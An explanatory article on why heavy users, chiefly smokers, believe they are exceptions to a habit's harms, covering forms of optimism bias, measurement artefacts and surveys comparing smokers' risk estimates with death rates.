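# Bias in judging one's own harm from a habit: why heavy users tend to believe they are the exception

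## The belief that one is the exception, and four things it can mean

Many people who smoke, drink, gamble or use a technology heavily accept that the habit is harmful but doubt that it harms them. Psychologists study this doubt as unrealistic optimism, or optimism bias, which means expecting a better personal future than the evidence supports. The research goes back to a 1980 study of college students by the psychologist Neil Weinstein. According to Klein's *Optimistic Bias*, most of the students thought they were less likely than other students to divorce or have a drinking problem, and more likely to own a home or live past 80. Later researchers reported the same tendency in other groups, including adolescents, women marines and smokers. In this literature, a heavy user is someone whose consumption is high for the population under study, and researchers draw the line in different places.

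The belief is hard to assess because people use the same few words for quite different claims. Suppose Ray, who is fifty and smokes twenty cigarettes a day, knows that smoking causes lung cancer but says, "It won't happen to me." He could mean any of four things.

| Claim | What Ray means | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | I will not get lung cancer. | He gets lung cancer. |
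| Comparison | I am less likely to get it than other men who smoke as much. | His risk equals or exceeds theirs. |
| Absolute estimate | My chance of getting it is low, say 2 in 100. | His chance is well above 2 in 100. |
| Causal claim | Smoking is not harming me now. | His health today would be better if he had not smoked. |

Ray may hold all four beliefs at once without distinguishing them. But different evidence bears on each, and he can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

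The causal claim differs from the others because it concerns the present and because testing it would require comparing Ray with how he would be if he had never smoked. When he loses his breath on the stairs, the cause could be cigarettes, age or lack of exercise. Pickard (2016), in *Denial in Addiction*, argues that people need causal knowledge of this kind to see that they have a drug problem, and that it can be hard to get. How far to trust a causal self-report, a person's own statement of what a product has done to them, is therefore a separate question. Knowing whether smoking has harmed Ray so far would also tell us little about his future. He may be short of breath today and never get cancer, or have no detectable illness now and develop cancer later.

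### A risk and an outcome

Suppose that 15 of every 100 men like Ray will get lung cancer. That share is the base rate, the proportion of a group to whom an outcome happens. Fifteen is a realistic number. Crispo, Brennan and colleagues (2004), in *The cumulative risk of lung cancer among current, ex- and never-smokers*, compared 6,523 men who had lung cancer with 9,468 who did not, added national cancer rates, and estimated the chance of developing the disease by age 75. For men who went on smoking it was 15.7% in the UK, 14.3% in Germany and 13.8% in Italy. For those on 25 or more a day it ran from 20% to 26% in the same countries. For men who had never smoked it was below 1%. (The estimates assume that nothing else kills the man first, so the share of smokers who actually live to get lung cancer is somewhat lower.)

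If all 100 men predict that they will escape, 85 of them will be right. Suppose each man also puts his own chance of falling ill at 2 in 100. If that estimate were sound, about 2 of them would fall ill, but 15 do. Assuming for now that all 100 run the same risk, every one of them has underestimated it more than sevenfold, including the 85 who correctly predicted that they would stay well.

Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic (2017), in *What is unrealistic optimism?*, make the same point with a die. If Liam thinks he has a 1 in 2 chance of throwing a six and then throws one, he was still wrong about the chance. They add that if outcomes could refute risk estimates, every estimate other than 0 or 1 would be false, because the event either happens or does not.

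Anyone making a bare yes-or-no prediction is most likely to be right by answering "no" whenever the risk is under one half, and even men who smoke 25 cigarettes a day have a risk well below that. A heavy smoker who accepts these figures should therefore predict that he will escape lung cancer. A false prediction alone does not seem enough to show bias. Klein writes that a man who predicts he will not get prostate cancer, and then gets it, "would clearly be optimistically biased", but if the man's risk was one in ten, the evidence favoured his prediction. He was biased only if he was more confident than the odds justified.

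Jefferson and colleagues distinguish truth from rationality because a poorly supported belief can turn out true by luck, and a well-supported one can turn out false. They also imagine a case in which optimism changes the odds. An actuarial assessment puts Timothy's chance of a heart attack at 60%, but he believes it is 30%. His confidence lowers his stress, which reduces the real chance to 50%. His optimism has helped him, but he still underestimates his risk.

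The belief also depends on which harm the smoker has in mind. Joshy, Soga and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship of tobacco smoking to cause-specific mortality*, followed 178,169 Australians aged 45 and over for about nine years. Compared with people who had never smoked, current smokers died of lung cancer at about 18 times the rate, of chronic lung disease at 36 times the rate, and of coronary heart disease at more than twice the rate. So some of the 85 men who correctly predict that they will escape lung cancer will still die of another disease caused by smoking.

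### Whose base rate

The hundred men in the example all ran the same risk, but real smokers do not, so it is unclear how to determine Ray's own risk. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, asks what it means to speak of "the risk" that a man called Sam will die in the next twelve months. We usually choose some characteristics, such as age, sex, smoking and exercise, find the people in the mortality data who match Sam on them, and calculate the share who died. That share changes if we choose different characteristics, and as we add more, the matching group shrinks until it contains only Sam. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) concludes that nobody can measure an individual probability, but with enough data one can measure the average over a large group, and if the average forecast doesn't match it, the forecasts are wrong.

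Ray's estimate of "2 in 100" can therefore be checked only against the outcomes of all the men who give that estimate for themselves, not against Ray's alone. If about 2% of them develop lung cancer, the estimate was right for the group, whatever the rate among smokers in general. If 15% do, the estimate was too low.

A comparison also needs a reference group, the people someone compares themselves with. Ray is almost certainly wrong if he claims a lower risk than men who have never smoked, but he may be right if he claims a lower risk than other men who smoke twenty a day, and the claim alone doesn't show whether he is. Klein gives the example of a woman who thinks her risk of breast cancer is below average. If she has none of the risk factors, she may be quite accurate, or even too pessimistic. Surveys often ask people to compare themselves with "the average person of your age and sex",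 a group in which most people do not smoke, so Ray would underestimate his risk even if he answered "average".

A person can also believe he is at lower risk than similar people and still overestimate his own risk. Suppose Ray believes that men who smoke as he does have a 40% chance of lung cancer and that his own chance is 25%, when the true figure for all of them, including Ray, is 15%. He shows what psychologists call comparative optimism, because he rates his risk below that of similar people, but he is pessimistic in absolute terms, because he rates it above its true value. Jefferson and colleagues point out that researchers establish comparative and absolute optimism in different ways and that the two may be uncorrelated.

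When most smokers in a group call their own risk below average, they can all be right if they are referring to the mean, but some must be wrong if they are referring to the median. If 80 of the hundred men have a risk of 7.5% and the other 20 have a risk of 45%, then on average six of the 80 and nine of the 20 will fall ill. The mean risk is still 15%, and 80 men can truthfully say that theirs is below it. The median is the risk of the man in the middle when all of them line up in order of risk. Here it is 7.5%, and nobody is below it. No more than half the members of any group can be below the median.

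Lung cancer risk among smokers has this lopsided shape. *Evaluation of the Lung Cancer Risks at Which to Screen* applied a risk model to about 74,000 current and former smokers in a screening trial. About 65% of them had a predicted six-year risk below 1.51%, while 1.8% of the whole group went on to develop the disease. Some of that spread comes from people who had quit long before. Yet in a second trial, limited to people with a history of heavy smoking, about 57% of those who received chest X-rays were in risk bands where the death rate from lung cancer was below the average for the whole X-ray group. For Germany, *Risk prediction models versus simplified selection criteria* compared four such models, which placed between 54% and 69% of future lung cancers in the highest-risk fifth of current and former smokers, compared with 60% in the invented hundred. A smoker who says his risk is below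 the average smoker's is therefore right more often than not, if by "average" he means the arithmetic mean.

### Ignorance, accepted risk, insincerity and denial

A person can keep smoking without believing any of the four claims. Guillaumier, Bonevski and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Exempting Beliefs and Intention to Quit Smoking*, asked 354 smokers at a welfare agency in Sydney whether they agreed with 16 statements. Of these smokers, 24% agreed that the medical evidence against smoking is exaggerated. Someone who believes this underestimates the danger to everyone, so they don't need to think they are an exception. The survey also found that 12% would rather have a shorter life with the pleasure of smoking than a longer one without it, and 14% agreed that since you have to die of something, you may as well enjoy yourself and smoke. These people accept a risk for the sake of pleasure, and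 they may be right about how large it is.

Outright claims of exemption were less common. Only 7.9% thought they must have the sort of health or genes that lets a person smoke without harm, though 12% thought they would have to smoke a lot more than they did to put their health at risk. Guillaumier and colleagues call all 16 statements self-exempting beliefs. The term is more useful if kept for beliefs that accept the general danger but give a reason why it does not apply to oneself, because different beliefs need different remedies. Facts about smoking may persuade someone who thinks the evidence is exaggerated, but Ray already knows those facts. The people surveyed were poor and mostly female, so the percentages may not hold for smokers in general.

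Another possibility is that Ray does not believe what he says and only wants to end the interview. Simmons and Massey, in *Is optimism real?* (2012), tested whether American football fans meant their optimistic predictions. Each fan predicted the winner of one game and was offered either $5 or $50 for a correct prediction. Even with $50 at stake, fans of a team were much more likely than neutral fans to predict that it would win. This is decent evidence that people mean their optimism, but a smoker or gambler talking to a doctor may have much more to be ashamed of than a football fan does.

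A subtler version of the objection is that such people are sincerely expressing a hope. The philosopher Owen Flanagan takes this view of positive illusions in general. People who hope to stay well need only think that staying well is possible and good, so they can keep hoping despite almost any statistic. Jefferson and colleagues reply that people defend these statements and act on them as they do beliefs, for instance by going without health insurance because they assume they will not fall seriously ill. Their examples of everyday conduct are anecdotal, as they acknowledge, and the line between hope and belief is probably blurred for many of these people.

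Clinicians who treat addiction usually use "denial" to mean something stronger than a mistaken estimate. Pickard describes it as a form of motivated belief or self-deception, perhaps even delusion at the extreme, that keeps people from knowing that their drug use is causing the damage around them. It bears mainly on the causal claim. Ray could reach his "2 in 100" without denial, for example by misremembering a newspaper article. Denial also differs from anosognosia, a lack of awareness that goes with brain damage. Patients who are unaware that their left side is paralysed often have damage to parietal and frontal areas on the right of the brain, according to *Maladaptive Denial of Severe Pain and Acute Orthopedic Injuries*.

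### What depends on the difference

Ray's prediction that he will probably escape lung cancer is a poor guide to whether he should stop smoking, because it is true whether he stops or not. Crispo and colleagues estimate that a man in the UK who stops at about fifty has a 5.6% chance of lung cancer by age 75, against 15.7% for one who continues. Ray can see only from these absolute estimates that stopping would lower his risk by about ten percentage points.

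One argument against taxing or restricting cigarettes is that buyers know the dangers and have decided the pleasure is worth them. This applies to the smokers in Sydney who would accept a shorter life, provided they know roughly how much shorter, but not to a man who knows the risk to other smokers and believes, for no reason he could defend, that his own is a seventh of it.

The same ambiguity affects surveys that ask users about themselves, whether they use cigarettes, social media or AI chatbots. Someone who answers "no" to "Is this bad for you?" may mean that it has done no damage so far, that it will do none, that it harms them less than it harms others, or that they would rather not discuss it. If 85 of 100 users answer "no", the number who are unharmed could be well above or well below 85.

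## Testing whether a group is too optimistic about itself

Ray's answer alone cannot show whether he underestimates his risk, but the answers of a large group may show that many of its members do. Neil Weinstein used this idea in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), asking 258 college students how their own chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates'. Some events were good, such as winning professional recognition, and others were bad, such as developing a stomach ulcer. Overall, the students rated their chances as above average for the good events and below average for the bad ones.

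Any one student may be right to claim a below-average risk, but a whole group can't be below its own average. If everyone in the group rates their own risk on a scale where 0 means "the same as average", the answers should average 0. If the mean is below 0, the group has claimed less risk than it has. Researchers can run this test without medical records and without waiting forty years to see who falls ill.

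Later researchers usually asked people to compare their own chance of an event with the average person's by circling a number from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd distinguish this direct method from an indirect one, in which people estimate the two chances separately and the researcher compares them.

In a second study, Weinstein had students list the factors they thought affected their own chances. When other students read these lists, their optimism shrank but did not disappear. They had apparently overlooked some of their classmates' reasons for feeling safe.

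Psychologists sometimes call the result an illusion of invulnerability, but the name is too strong, since someone who puts his own risk at 10% and the average at 15% doesn't think he is invulnerable. It is also doubtful that this is mainly a failing of the young, as many people think. Quadrel, Fischhoff and Davis (1993), in *Adolescent (In)vulnerability*, asked teenagers, their parents and a separate group of high-risk teenagers to judge the chance of various harms to themselves and to others. All three groups saw themselves as facing somewhat less risk than others, and the tendency was no stronger in the teenagers than in the adults.

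### Four kinds of optimism and the evidence each needs

Weinstein's test detects only one of the four kinds of unrealistic optimism that Shepperd, Klein, Waters and Weinstein distinguished in 2013. The kinds differ in whether the error is absolute or comparative and whether the researcher finds it in one person or in a group.

| | In one person | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Her estimate is lower than her own risk, as a risk calculator gives it. | The mean estimate is lower than the share of the group to whom the event happens. |
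| Comparative | She ranks herself as safer than her risk factors warrant. | The mean answer is "less likely than average". |

Only the group comparison works without outside facts. Jefferson and colleagues stress that nobody can establish that a single person is unrealistically optimistic without knowing that person's actual risk. Sometimes an outcome can be used instead, as when a student predicts a course grade and then receives it.

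Absolute and comparative optimism can move in opposite directions. McColl, Debin and colleagues (2021), in *Are People Optimistically Biased about the Risk of COVID-19 Infection?*, surveyed 12,378 people in France, Italy, Switzerland and the UK at three points between February and April 2020. Absolute optimism about infection fell as the epidemic grew, while comparative optimism rose. McColl and colleagues think that people were becoming more accurate about their own risk but overestimating everyone else's. If so, the gap between self and others grew because people were too pessimistic about others, and a researcher who measured only the gap would have wrongly concluded that people were becoming less realistic about their own risk.

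### How accurate people can look too optimistic

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: a cautionary note*, argued that Weinstein's test can make people look optimistic when they are not. They described three statistical artefacts, which are patterns produced by the method of measurement rather than by the people measured. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) explain all three in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*.

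Scale attenuation is the easiest to see. Suppose that 6% of people will get lung cancer and that everyone knows their own future. The 6% who will fall ill circle +3. The other 94% know that their risk is zero, which is a little below the average of 6%, so they circle −1. The mean answer is

.06 × 3 + .94 × (−1) = −0.76.

This group is too optimistic by the usual reading, even though every member has perfect knowledge and has answered sensibly. For the answers to average zero, the future patients would have to circle a number near +16, but the scale stops at +3. If the healthy majority circled −3 instead, which is equally defensible, the mean would drop to −2.64.

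This can happen even if people can't foresee their own future, as long as they have some true information that sets them apart from the average, such as a family history. Suppose the hundred smokers from the earlier example, 80 with a risk of 7.5% and 20 with a risk of 45%, know which group they are in. If the 80 circle −1 and the 20 circle +3, the mean is −0.2. Without any such information, they would all have to circle 0.

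The second artefact is minority undersampling. Pluses and minuses should balance in a whole population, but a sample is more likely to contain too few members of a small minority than too many. If a sample of 100 included five future lung cancer patients instead of six, the mean in the example would fall from −0.76 to −0.80. I think this is the weakest of the three artefacts.

More samples have too few future patients than too many, but those with too many are further from the true proportion. These errors cancel out over many studies and become negligible in very large studies.

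The third artefact, base rate regression, arises because people misjudge how common things are. Random errors tend to pull their estimates towards the middle of the scale, so they overestimate rare events. Suppose again that 6 in 100 women will get a disease, but that they all believe the figure is 12. Suppose also that a warning sign appears in 80% of the women who will get it and 20% of those who won't. If a woman applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to her mistaken base rate, she will put her own risk at about 35% if she has the sign and 3% if she doesn't. Because the disease is rarer than the women think, fewer of them have the sign than they would expect. Their estimates for themselves therefore average about 11%, against the 12% they give for the average woman. They look optimistic, although their estimates are nearly double their true risk.

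### Five studies that allow for the artefacts

All three artefacts grow stronger as the event becomes rarer, and they work the same way for good events as for bad ones. Accurate people should therefore seem pessimistic about rare good events, such as marrying a millionaire, while wishful thinkers should overrate their chances. Weinstein's original list could not separate these predictions well because most of its good events, such as owning a home, were common and most of its bad ones were rare.

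Harris and colleagues tested the two predictions on 102 female students in Cardiff, using 40 events. Most came from Weinstein's list, but they made some of the good events rarer, for example by changing "living past 80" to "living past 90". The students rated their own chances compared with the average on a scale from −5 to +5. The mean was −0.32 for bad events, which is the usual result, and −0.46 for good events, so they thought themselves less likely than average to experience either kind. Their estimates of how common each event was explained 58% of the variation between events, and the event's desirability to them explained nothing further.

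For example, the students rated their risk of lung cancer well below average (−1.21) but their risk of any kind of cancer slightly above average (+0.34). They thought cancer in general was far more common than lung cancer. It is hard to see why wishful thinking would lower only the first rating. But many of them presumably did not smoke, so they had good reason to rate their risk of lung cancer as low.

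The other four studies dropped the comparison with an average person. Everyone saw the same information about a risk, and the studies tested only whether people gave a lower estimate when the risk was their own.

- In the second study, 95 students looked at a grid of hospital beds, some of them contaminated with an often fatal virus, and estimated the chance that a patient would get a contaminated bed. Estimates were slightly higher when the patient was "you" than when it was a student called Sarah.
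- In the third, 389 Americans judged the chance of losing $100 on dice and the chance that a falling container would poison a city's water. It made no reliable difference whether they or other people would suffer.
- In the fourth, 200 people in London considered a game in which a player draws a counter from a bag four times, returning it each time, and loses £5 if the one red counter out of six ever comes up. They gave no lower figure for themselves than for another player.
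- The fifth repeated the game with clearer instructions and analysed 189 people. Those who stood to lose their own £5 gave higher estimates than those who judged someone else's chances.

In the third and fourth studies, people also rated bad outcomes as more likely than neutral ones with the same odds, which is the reverse of wishful thinking. That effect did not appear in the fifth study.

These results are good evidence that people do not automatically lower their estimate of a probability because the harm would fall on them. They apply less directly to Ray, because Harris and colleagues gave people all the relevant facts. They acknowledge that a bias could enter earlier, when people search for facts. A smoker chooses which relatives to remember and which articles to read, and he has much more at stake than a student looking at a grid, because he has a habit to defend.

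The results also do not show that comparative judgements are accurate. Another explanation, egocentrism, fits the Cardiff data equally well. A woman may reason that she is unlikely to get a rare disease and forget that the same is true of everyone else. She would then wrongly call her risk below average, without any wish to deceive herself. Harris and colleagues did not try to separate egocentrism from the artefacts, because they were testing for motivated optimism. The difference between egocentrism and the artefacts matters a good deal when asking whether heavy users are mistaken, because an egocentric smoker is still wrong about how his risk compares with other people's.

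### The reply, and the evidence since 2017

Shepperd and colleagues had replied to Harris and Hahn in 2013, arguing that the objection applies mainly to comparative optimism in groups, one of four kinds of optimism, and that even there it is less serious than it seems. Harris and colleagues accept that the artefacts directly threaten only that kind, but point out that the vast majority of the research concerns it. On how serious the problem is, they cite an earlier experiment by Otten and van der Pligt, who found more comparative optimism on a scale from −4 to +4 than on one from −100 to +100. So the choice of scale accounts for at least some of the effect.

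FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that Chan and Feldman (2020) repeated a 1984 study by Weinstein and found the same result for comparative risk, though a weaker one, with an average difference of 0.40 standard deviations. But Harris and Hahn never doubted that people give such answers, so a replication that asks the same kind of question cannot settle what the answers mean.

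A much larger survey has the same problem. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* (Hoorens, Scambler and colleagues, 2022) reports on 8,696 Dutch-speaking adults, nearly all in Belgium, questioned during the first COVID-19 lockdown. As a group, they thought they were less likely than others of their age and gender to catch the virus or become severely ill. Undersampling can hardly matter with so many people. But participants answered on a five-point scale, and intensive care was a rare outcome, so scale attenuation could have contributed. Hoorens and colleagues note that the usual inference fails if a risk is extremely unevenly spread. The participants were also volunteers, who may have been more careful than the average person with whom they compared themselves.

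Much of the debate is now about how people revise their estimates after good and bad news, and critics have raised similar statistical objections there. Marks and Baines (2017), in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, report that these critics, including Shah, Harris and Hahn, doubt that people in general are biased towards optimism, but allow that particular groups, such as smokers and gamblers, could be more optimistic than average.

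### Tests that escape the objection

Asking about the median avoids the problem of lopsided risks, since at most half of a group can have a risk below it. In a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, most participants rated themselves far above the median for driving safety and skill. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* describes a successful replication with 1,203 people.

Some of those drivers must be wrong, but they may not be unreasonable. Imagine 100 drivers, 20 of whom have had a crash, all from the worse half. Of the 80 with clean records, 50 belong to the better half. Each of the 80 can reasonably think "I am probably better than most", although 30 of them are mistaken. This defence is weaker for bolder claims. People who place themselves in the safest tenth can be right more often than not only if they make up less than a fifth of the group.

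A stronger design compares each person's estimate with a risk score calculated from their age, health and habits. *Correlates of unrealistic risk beliefs in a nationally representative sample* (2011) did this for breast cancer in 14,426 American women. About 44% were too optimistic, 12% were too pessimistic and 35% were accurate, while the rest gave no usable answer. This method let the researchers identify which women were wrong without assuming that the group's answers should average out.

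Other studies of this kind have found groups to be too pessimistic. In *Breast cancer risk, worry, and anxiety*, 81% of the women at low or average risk overestimated their lifetime chance of breast cancer. Women at low, intermediate and high risk gave mean estimates of 46%, 39% and 48%, so their estimates had almost no relation to their actual risk. The study asked for percentages, which people tend to set too high for uncommon events.

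Results for heart disease also conflict. *Cardiovascular risk factor distribution and subjective risk estimation in urban women* found that 49% of a sample of women in Berlin underestimated their risk and 10% overestimated it. In *Cardiovascular disease risk perception among community adults in South China*, 7% of participants underestimated their risk and 63% overestimated it. Both studies asked people to choose from three levels of risk, and participants may have defined "moderate" differently from the researchers.

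The Chinese figures also show how risk categories can make heavy users look as if they are in denial. People in the top category can err only by underestimating their risk, just as those in the bottom category can err only by overestimating it. Of the 87 people whose calculated risk was high, 51% underestimated it. Across all 692 participants, 61% rated their risk as low or moderate, so if everyone had answered without regard to their real risk, about 61% of the high-risk group would have underestimated it, slightly more than actually did.

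Risk scores can themselves be wrong. Cainzos-Achirica and Blaha (2015), in *Cardiovascular risk perception in women*, warn that heart risk scores are often inaccurate when doctors use them in a different country or decade from the one the data came from. DAIC (2015), a cardiology news outlet, reported on a study that followed people aged 50 to 74 for a decade. Four of the five scores it examined had overestimated the risk, by 37% to 154% in men and by 8% to 67% in women. If the score used in Berlin overestimated risk by a similar amount, some of the women who seemed to underestimate their risk had judged it correctly.

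Researchers can check a comparative claim in the same way, by ranking people on their risk factors. *Discordance Between Perceived Risk and Cardiovascular Health in Women of Reproductive Age* compared women's views of their heart risk relative to their peers with their actual rank for their age on a measure of heart health. The two agreed in 54% of cases, less than the 59% expected by chance. This is hard to reconcile with the view that artefacts explain all apparent optimism, because Harris and Hahn's argument that accurate people can look optimistic assumes that people know something about where they stand. These women seem to have known very little about that, at least for heart disease.

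The remaining option is to compare a group's mean estimate with the rate at which the harm occurs among people like them. This doesn't require a seven-point scale, individual scores or a comparison with an average person, but it does require good records and a long wait. Random error pushes estimates of uncommon harms upwards, so smokers who were guessing would tend to overstate a lung cancer risk of 15%. A mean estimate well below 15% would therefore be strong evidence of optimism, but a mean above it could come from poor guessing and would not show that smokers judge their own risk accurately.

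## What smokers believe about their own risk, compared with death rates

Smokers are the best group for comparing beliefs about risk with death rates, because cigarettes do a great deal of harm and epidemiologists have measured it for decades. Even so, some researchers find that smokers greatly underestimate their risk, and others find that they overestimate it.

The clearest evidence on how smokers see their own risk compared with other smokers' comes from the 2003 Health Information National Trends Survey, which interviewed 6,369 American adults by telephone, including 1,245 smokers. In earlier research, smokers who filled in a questionnaire alone usually rated their risk below the average smoker's, but those who spoke to an interviewer mostly did not, perhaps because they were reluctant to defend such a claim aloud. The 2003 survey avoided this problem by asking each smoker for only one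 of the two ratings. A random half rated how likely they were to develop lung cancer, and the other half rated how likely the average smoker of their own sex was to develop it. On a scale from 1 ("very low") to 5 ("very high"), the mean answer was 3.17 for oneself and 3.77 for the average smoker.

The questions were assigned at random, so the two halves should have had about the same real risk. Part of the gap may still have causes other than bias. The question did not say "if you go on smoking", so someone who expected to quit soon had a reason to give a lower rating, and the statistical artefacts that affect comparative ratings could also have widened the gap.

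Interviewers also asked how the risk compared with a non-smoker's, and the answers could be checked against death rates. Smokers chose from the same, a little higher, twice, five times, or ten or more times. Of those who answered for themselves, 55% said twice or less. The real figure was about nine times even for light smokers, judging by lung cancer deaths among people in their late seventies who had started smoking at around twenty. Smokers also underestimated the average smoker's risk, but by less. When the answers were converted to numbers, the mean was 5.5 times a non-smoker's risk for oneself and 7.0 times for the average smoker.

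### Estimates that hardly rise with consumption

Lung cancer risk climbs steeply with the number of cigarettes smoked per day, but smokers' estimates of their own risk in the 2003 survey had little relation to how much they smoked. The correlation was 0.09, so consumption accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the estimates. The correlation was 0.07 for estimates of risk relative to a non-smoker and 0.19 for estimates of the risk of any cancer.

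Heavy smokers can underestimate their risk more than light smokers do without being any more defensive. Suppose that light smokers have nine times a non-smoker's risk and heavy smokers twenty times, but both groups believe their own risk is five times a non-smoker's. Light smokers then estimate their relative risk at a little over half its true value, and heavy smokers at only a quarter. Heavy smokers are further off because they hold the same belief while smoking much more.

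Guessing would also flatten the slope, because a guess does not depend on how much the guesser smokes. But guesses scattered around a typical value should be too high for light smokers and too low for heavy ones, and in this survey the answers were too low at every level of smoking. The list of answers weakens that argument somewhat. Three of the five options were "twice" or less, and only one was above the light smokers' true figure, so 60% of people picking at random would also have said twice or less. But random picking can't explain why smokers chose higher answers from the same list when asked about somebody else.

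Many of the smokers probably had no definite figure in mind. On average they rated their chance of lung cancer slightly higher than their chance of getting any cancer at all, which is impossible.

Ayanian and Cleary (1999), in *Perceived Risks of Heart Disease and Cancer Among Cigarette Smokers*, analysed a 1995 survey of 3,031 Americans aged 25 to 74, including 737 smokers. People who had never had a heart attack rated their risk of one as higher than, lower than or about the same as that of others of their age and sex, and people who had never had cancer did the same for cancer. Most people of any age do not smoke, so "higher" was the right answer for nearly every smoker, except a few whose family history, diet or exercise might offset the risk. Only 29% of smokers rated their risk of heart attack as higher and 40% their risk of cancer, compared with 15% and 17% of non-smokers.

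Heavy smokers (40 or more cigarettes a day) judged their risk more accurately, but only 39% thought their risk of a heart attack was above average, and 49% thought so for cancer. Even among smokers who already had angina (chest pain caused by poor blood supply to the heart), only 49% thought their risk of a heart attack was above average.

After adjusting for age, education, health and several other differences, Ayanian and Cleary found that the odds of saying "higher" were 3.7 times as great for these heavy smokers as for people smoking fewer than 20 a day in the case of heart attack, and 3.1 times as great in the case of cancer. Heavy smokers seem to recognize that their risk is above average more often than light smokers do, but about half of them did not. This need not contradict the 2003 result, which suggests that heavy smokers who know they are in more danger than most people have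 only a vague idea of how much more.

Some smokers believe the danger starts at a level of smoking they have not reached. For *Smoking too few cigarettes to be at risk?* (2007), Peretti-Watel, Constance and colleagues asked 979 French smokers how many cigarettes a day, and how many years of smoking, it takes to bring on a risk of cancer. 44% named a daily number higher than their own, and a further 20% thought the risk became high only after more years than they had smoked. Those who thought they smoked too little to be in danger were also less likely to say they feared a smoking-related cancer, so the answer seems to reflect how they felt about their own risk.

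The belief about years is partly sensible, because the risk builds up over time and someone three years into the habit has accumulated little of it. The belief about daily number is much harder to defend, because even light smokers have several times a non-smoker's risk. It is also more common than the Sydney survey would suggest, where only 12% agreed that they would have to smoke a lot more to put their health at risk. People may be more willing to name a threshold that exempts them than to say outright that they are exempt, though the two samples also differed in other ways.

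If smokers think smoking becomes dangerous at a fixed threshold, say ten cigarettes a day, light smokers will feel reassured and heavy smokers will be alarmed. If they raise the threshold as they smoke more, all of them will feel reassured, and their estimates of their own risk won't rise with the amount they smoke. The 44% figure includes both light and heavy smokers, so it is consistent with either possibility.

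### The claim that smokers overestimate the danger

The economist Kip Viscusi looked at beliefs about smokers in general and came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that smokers overestimate the risk. The main evidence was a national telephone survey of more than 3,000 people aged 16 and over, who estimated how many of 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. According to Reason's *Up in Smoke* (1993), smokers' average estimate was 37%, when the US surgeon general put the risk between 5% and 10%, and Viscusi's own surveys gave similar results. Even the risk for men who keep smoking, about 15%, is less than half of what smokers believed.

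When Viscusi asked how many of 100 smokers would die of any illness because they smoked, smokers said 47 on average and non-smokers said 56. The evidence available in 1991 suggested between 18 and 36, so by that estimate both groups overstated the risk. But health agencies now often say that tobacco kills up to half of the smokers who never quit, which would make the smokers' answer close to right.

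In *Risk Beliefs and Smoking Behavior*, Viscusi and Hakes (2008) again found, using later surveys from 1997 and 1998, that smokers overestimated the risk of lung cancer, the risk of dying from smoking and the years of life lost. People with higher estimates were less likely to start smoking and more likely to quit. Viscusi argued from such results that smokers have weighed the dangers against the pleasure, and that young people overestimate the dangers even more than adults do.

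In *Do Adolescent Smokers Know the Risks?* (1998), the psychologist Paul Slovic objected that Viscusi had asked people about the risk to 100 other smokers, and that people can think smoking is very dangerous for others but much less so for themselves. He also argued that people can know the chance of lung cancer without knowing what it is like to have it, that smokers may not grasp how the danger builds up over some 300,000 cigarettes, and that young people misjudge how hard it will be to quit.

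To test the point about accumulation, Slovic surveyed high-school students in a small coastal town in Oregon. Nearly all of them, smokers included, agreed that smoking a pack a day will eventually harm health. But of the 50 students who smoked six or more cigarettes a day, about a third agreed that a pack a day carries "really no risk at all" for the first few years, and about 40% thought the next cigarette would probably do no harm. Non-smokers were considerably less likely to agree with either statement. Half of these 50 smokers also thought that harmful effects rarely appear until someone has smoked for many years, which is a fair description of lung cancer. The sample was small and came from one town, but it shows how a young smoker can accept all the risks in Viscusi's survey and still see no reason to stop this year.

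The dispute reached court when the US government sued the tobacco companies. In *Defendants' Written Direct Examination of W. Kip Viscusi*, Viscusi testified for the companies that the public thinks smoking is more dangerous than scientists have estimated, and denied that smokers show any optimism bias about disease. In *Written Direct Examination of Neil Weinstein, Ph.D*, Weinstein testified for the government that people's understanding of the risks is "limited and superficial", and too poor for them to make an informed decision to smoke.

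Slovic's objection about other smokers is sound, but it does not show that smokers underestimate their own risk. A smoker can rate his own risk below other smokers' and still overestimate it, as Ray does in the earlier example. This may be quite common for lung cancer.

*Attitudes towards lung cancer screening in socioeconomically deprived and heavy smoking communities*, a small survey of a high-risk population, found similar results. Of about 45 current smokers, 20 agreed that they would get lung cancer at some point in their lives, and 16 thought their lifetime risk was higher than other smokers'. The sample is so small that the true share expecting lung cancer could easily be 30% or 60%. Either would exceed the 20% to 26% risk estimated for men who smoke 25 or more cigarettes a day, so as a group these smokers did not think they were immune.

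### Too high and too low at the same time

Much of the disagreement disappears when the same people estimate the risk for both smokers and people who have never smoked. *Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking* (Krosnick, Malhotra and colleagues, 2017) reported a telephone survey from 2000 of about 460 current and former smokers. Respondents estimated how many people would get lung cancer among 1,000 adults who had never smoked and among 1,000 who had smoked a pack a day for 20 years from the age of 20. The researchers then calculated the difference and the ratio between each person's two estimates.

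| | Median answer | Actual figure (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per 1,000 people who never smoked | 100 | 4 |
| Cases per 1,000 smokers | 500 | 30 |
| Extra cases among smokers | 200 | 26 |
| Smokers' risk as a multiple of non-smokers' | 2.5 | 7 |

(The actual figures are for deaths, which run somewhat below the number of cases. The figure for smokers is far below 15% because the imagined smokers stop at forty, a detail that some respondents may have missed.)

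Almost everyone (99.5%) overestimated the smokers' risk, but 75% underestimated how many times greater it was than a non-smoker's. Someone might, for example, answer 200 for non-smokers and 500 for smokers. The first number is 50 times too high and the second about 17 times, so the ratio between them, 2.5, is too low. Viscusi could rightly call this person alarmed about smoking, and Weinstein could rightly say that the person has little idea how much difference smoking makes.

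People who think that 100 in 1,000 non-smokers will get lung cancer are overestimating the disease for everyone, so much of their overestimate for smokers may not be about smoking. About a fifth of the respondents answered exactly 500 for smokers, a number people often give when they don't know. But excluding everyone who answered 500 to either question lowered the mean estimate for smokers only from 480 to 435, so such answers cannot account for most of the overestimation.

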